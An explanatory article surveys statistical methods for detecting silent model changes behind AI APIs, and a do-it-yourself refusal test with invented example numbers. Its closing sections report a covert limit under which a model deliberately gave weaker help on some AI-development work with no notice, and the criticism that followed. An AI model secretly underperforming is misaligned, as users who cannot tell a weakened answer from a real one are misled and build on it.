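Logs help only if the service reports the model's name accurately and the name changes whenever the model changes. Researchers have developed statistical methods that instead compare the model's output over time.

The most sensitive of these uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some services return them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Almost any retraining slightly changes all of a model's parameters, so even this meaningless request should produce slightly different log probabilities afterwards.

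The numbers also vary slightly without an update, because of rounding and differences between servers. The researchers therefore collect several responses before a suspected change and the same number after it. They average each token's log probability in both groups and calculate the mean difference:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a and b are a token's averages before and after, and n is the number of different tokens. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.65 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00. The differences are 0.15 and 0.20, so S is 0.175.

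The researchers use a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce a value that large. They pool all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups, calculate S again, and repeat this many times. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.175 or more, p = 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They scored it by how often it rated a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a repeated 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for a comparison of longer answers. The lead over the algebra test is small enough to be due to chance, but at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra test.

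The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (models as offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 a year for each endpoint. The true number may be higher, because they counted only large shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts such a model can still change the copy it runs. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, but found one in OpenAI's GPT-4o as hosted on Microsoft's Azure.

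They also asked some providers to confirm earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and some were probably trivial. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

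OpenRouter resells access to many models, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through it returned log probabilities. The ten providers in the study did not include Anthropic, so the results are not evidence for or against complaints about Claude.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

Some of the same researchers later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the model's visible output (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable reply.

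Such prompts are useful because a low temperature magnifies tiny differences. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and an update makes the first 1% more likely than the second. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the first token 50.25% of the time, a shift that would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the software raises the 1.01 ratio to the power of 1,000, which makes the first token about 21,000 times as likely as the second. The model then picks it almost every time, so a few requests are enough to reveal the change.

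For an ordinary prompt, a low temperature hides the change. If one token starts out four times as likely as the other, the model will pick it every time, both before and after such a small update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change in the model grows without limit for almost any border input and vanishes for all other inputs.

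To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different answers. They then send up to five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears. Later checks need only three replies per prompt.

Three replies to one prompt would not be enough. If the model is still evenly split between two answers, all three replies will match a quarter of the time, and the model will seem to have settled on one answer. The researchers reduce these false alarms by measuring the distance between the old and new answers for each prompt, then averaging over the prompts. To calculate the distance, they add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer and halve the total. For example, a move from 50/50 to 100/0 gives a distance of 0.5.

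B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as before when tested on altered copies of nine small models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. Log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate. The best other method that used only visible text scored 0.61 at a similar cost.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested. They left out expensive endpoints, so this figure may not apply to the leading closed models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the model's first token.

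In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this standard. One change matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Two other changes, both in a DeepSeek model, may have been similar substitutions at other companies.

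### Comparing the style of the answers

A third method is to look for changes in how a model writes. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features of each text, including its length, its share of long words, how positive it sounded, how varied its vocabulary was, and its perplexity, which is how poorly GPT-2, a small older model, predicted the text.

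They compared the samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For word counts, F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first sample with x words or fewer, and F₂(x) is the corresponding share in the second sample. If 60% of the old answers have at most 120 words but only 35% of the new ones do, the gap at 120 words is 0.25. D is the largest such gap at any length. The test can therefore detect a change in the spread of answer lengths even if the average stays the same.

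The researchers used five older OpenAI models. When they split each model's texts in half, the test correctly found no significant difference in perplexity between the halves. When they compared four pairs of different models, with 22,000 texts from each, D ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, far more than chance would produce. Length, long words and emotional tone also distinguished the models well, but readability and the use of common verbs were less reliable.

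Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from two models to simulate an update partway through a test. Using perplexity, they could detect a difference of four or five percentage points in the mixture, but not a difference of one point. A service that sent 1% of its requests to another model could therefore go undetected even with 22,000 texts in each sample.

Few users could collect that many texts. For two samples of n texts each, D has to reach about 1.36 × √(2/n) to pass the usual 5% threshold, which is 0.013 for 22,000 texts but 0.19 for 100. Suppose a model starts to refuse some requests and its refusals are much shorter than its answers. With 100 responses from before the change and 100 from after, the refusal rate would have to rise by about 19 percentage points before a test of length alone detected it. Reading the responses and counting the refusals would be simpler and more sensitive.

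### Why these methods can miss a stricter filter

All three methods can detect a change in a model's output, but they can't show that the model has become less willing to help. A faster chip or a new system prompt can change the probabilities without affecting any refusals. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their first method as a cheap first check, followed by a closer investigation if it detects a change.

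The tests may also miss a change in refusals. The researchers sent the letter "x", other one-token prompts or requests for fictional hotel reviews, and a security filter would presumably let these through however strict it was. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in July, coding requests triggered more blocks, but the model's reply to "x" could have stayed the same.

The switch to GPT-5.2 in February shows that whether a test detects a change can depend on the account and prompts it uses. If OpenAI had rerouted every request from the programmer's account, B3IT could have detected the older model from that account but not from a researcher's. If OpenAI had rerouted only the requests it flagged, no one sending harmless one-token prompts would have noticed.

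### A test that one user can run

A user who wants to know whether refusals have changed has to send the kind of request that might be refused. The requests should be legitimate ones from the user's own work, since the question is whether that work still goes through. A small test could look like this:

1. Collect about 20 past requests with the files they need, and write down what a useful answer to each would contain. Most should be routine, with a few that the model sometimes declines.
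2. Keep the set private and never change the wording. A developer may train later models on published test questions, which would make the results less informative.
3. Choose a dated snapshot if the provider offers one, and keep the program version, reasoning effort and account the same.
4. Start a new session for every attempt, with memory and web search turned off, so that nothing from earlier work affects the result.
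5. Run each request five times, on more than one day.
6. Send the same requests to a second model on the same days, as a control.

Requests that a model sometimes declines are useful for detecting a change, much as border inputs are. A slightly stricter policy may change the response to a request near the limit, but it won't change the response to one far from it. Responses to these requests also vary most by chance, so the user has to repeat them. Including routine requests is useful too, because a set made up only of requests near the limit could attract extra checks on the account.

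A snapshot isn't always available. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-5.3-Codex says that snapshots "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only name it lists has no date. For its security models, OpenAI warns that the version behind a general name can change and depends on the customer's approved access. It therefore helps users to record both the model name they requested and the one returned with each answer.

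The rest of the record should make it possible to tell a refusal by the model from a block by the provider.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Date, time and program version | Whether the change coincides with an update |
| Account, project and approved access | Whether the user's own limits have changed |
| Model requested and model that answered | A fallback or a redirected name |
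| Outcome: compliance, partial answer, refusal, provider block or fallback | Whether the user got less help, and in what form |
| Error code, category or on-screen notice | Which layer probably stopped the request |
| The full answer | Whether a later reader would judge it the same way |

OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error code can mean a suspension or, for some customers, a single blocked request. Sending a plainly harmless request straight afterwards can help distinguish the two. If that request fails with the same code, the problem is probably a suspension.

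A control model shows whether a change in refusals comes from the user's own set-up. An open-weight model on the user's own computer works well because no provider can change it. If it also starts to refuse more often, the user has probably altered the files, the harness or the way they score answers. An older release from the same company is a useful second control because it can reveal a change that affects the whole account.

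The invented results below are for 20 requests, each sent five times before and five times after a suspected change.

| Model | Refused or blocked before, of 100 | Refused or blocked after, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 8 | 27 |
| Older release, same company and account | 9 | 10 |
| Open-weight model on the user's computer | 2 | 2 |

The controls hardly changed, so the user's setup is probably not responsible. An account-wide restriction is also less likely, but still possible because OpenAI applies some of these restrictions to only certain models. If the 19 extra failures came with the category "cyber", the most likely cause is the filter on the model under test.

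Now suppose that all 19 came from four requests that the model had answered every time before. The user can be confident that the service now treats those four differently, because chance would hardly ever reverse so many repeated results. The user can be less sure that the service has become stricter on security work in general, because if requests were equally likely to change in either direction, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. To settle that question, the user needs to test additional requests rather than repeat the same four.

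For most people, the first finding is enough. Someone who needs those four tasks every week now knows that the new limits affect them and can send the provider reproducible examples.

### Saving a baseline in time

Users can't test an old release after the company has withdrawn it. On 2 June, KenkoGeek (2026) asked on OpenAI's forum for the return of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was less than four months old but no longer available in Codex to ChatGPT subscribers. Another user in the thread wrote that it remained available only through the API.

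A subscriber who had saved no results could still pay for API access and test the old model there. But OpenAI's safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, so comparing the old model in the API with its successor in Codex would mix the effects of changing the model and changing the safeguards. The problem is worse for Dima and colleagues' results, because OpenAI retired four of their five OpenAI models in January 2024 and nobody can now collect new answers from them.

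The best time to run the full set is while both releases are available. The user can then alternate between them on the same day, in the same program and from the same account. If that isn't possible, an earlier baseline is still useful, but any difference could come from a filter change between the two dates.

Complete answers are worth saving along with the number of refusals, because a user may decide months later that vague answers should count as partial, or may want a different person to score them. Without the full text, they can't apply the new rule to the older release and have to trust that they judged its answers by the same standard.

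### Hidden limits and disclosure

The hidden limit that Anthropic built into Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been hard to detect with a test like this. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model was meant to give deliberately weaker help with some work on advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. The user would get an answer with no refusal, error or notice. Fable 5's limits on security and biology were visible from the start, because users could see the switch to an older model.

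People learned of the limit from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, Anthropic's description of a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic estimated there that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, 100 requests chosen at random from that traffic would have had about a 3% chance of triggering it at all. AI developers would have encountered it far more often, but would still have had to tell a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary failure. One sign might have been Fable 5 doing worse than an older Claude model on AI development but better on other programming.

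When Anthropic abandoned the policy, it explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison quotes. People can probe a visible safeguard by trying different requests until one gets through, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false alarms.

Secrecy is reasonable against people who are trying to defeat a limit, because a clear error tells them that an attempt has failed. But it also leaves honest users worse off. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may build on it instead of switching to another model, as they could after a visible refusal. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected that Anthropic had taken away his access to the best models for his work in an "under the table fashion".

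Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for advanced AI research while promising to sabotage others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Notifying users does not address that objection. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised, called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and said that it would make the limit visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and show a notice every time, and it would give software that called the model directly a reason for the refusal. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

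Being open about limits can therefore make a service look as if it has become stricter. An AI developer who counted notices would have found none at launch and some a week later, though Fable 5 had been limiting this work all along. Some of the increase might have reflected more limiting, because of the extra false alarms, but the developer could not have told how much from the count.

The fallback notices in Anthropic's apps don't show whether the same request would have gone through a week earlier. Release notes sometimes help, as when Anthropic announced fewer interventions with Fable 5.1, but users can infer little about their own work from an average across all Claude Code sessions.

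Together AI's changelog is more useful for explaining a test result, because it gives the date of the change and the names of both models. OpenAI says on its page about its API checks that it is still calibrating them, but gives no dates for the adjustments. A user whose saved requests began to fail on a particular day could not tell from that page whether OpenAI had changed the filter.
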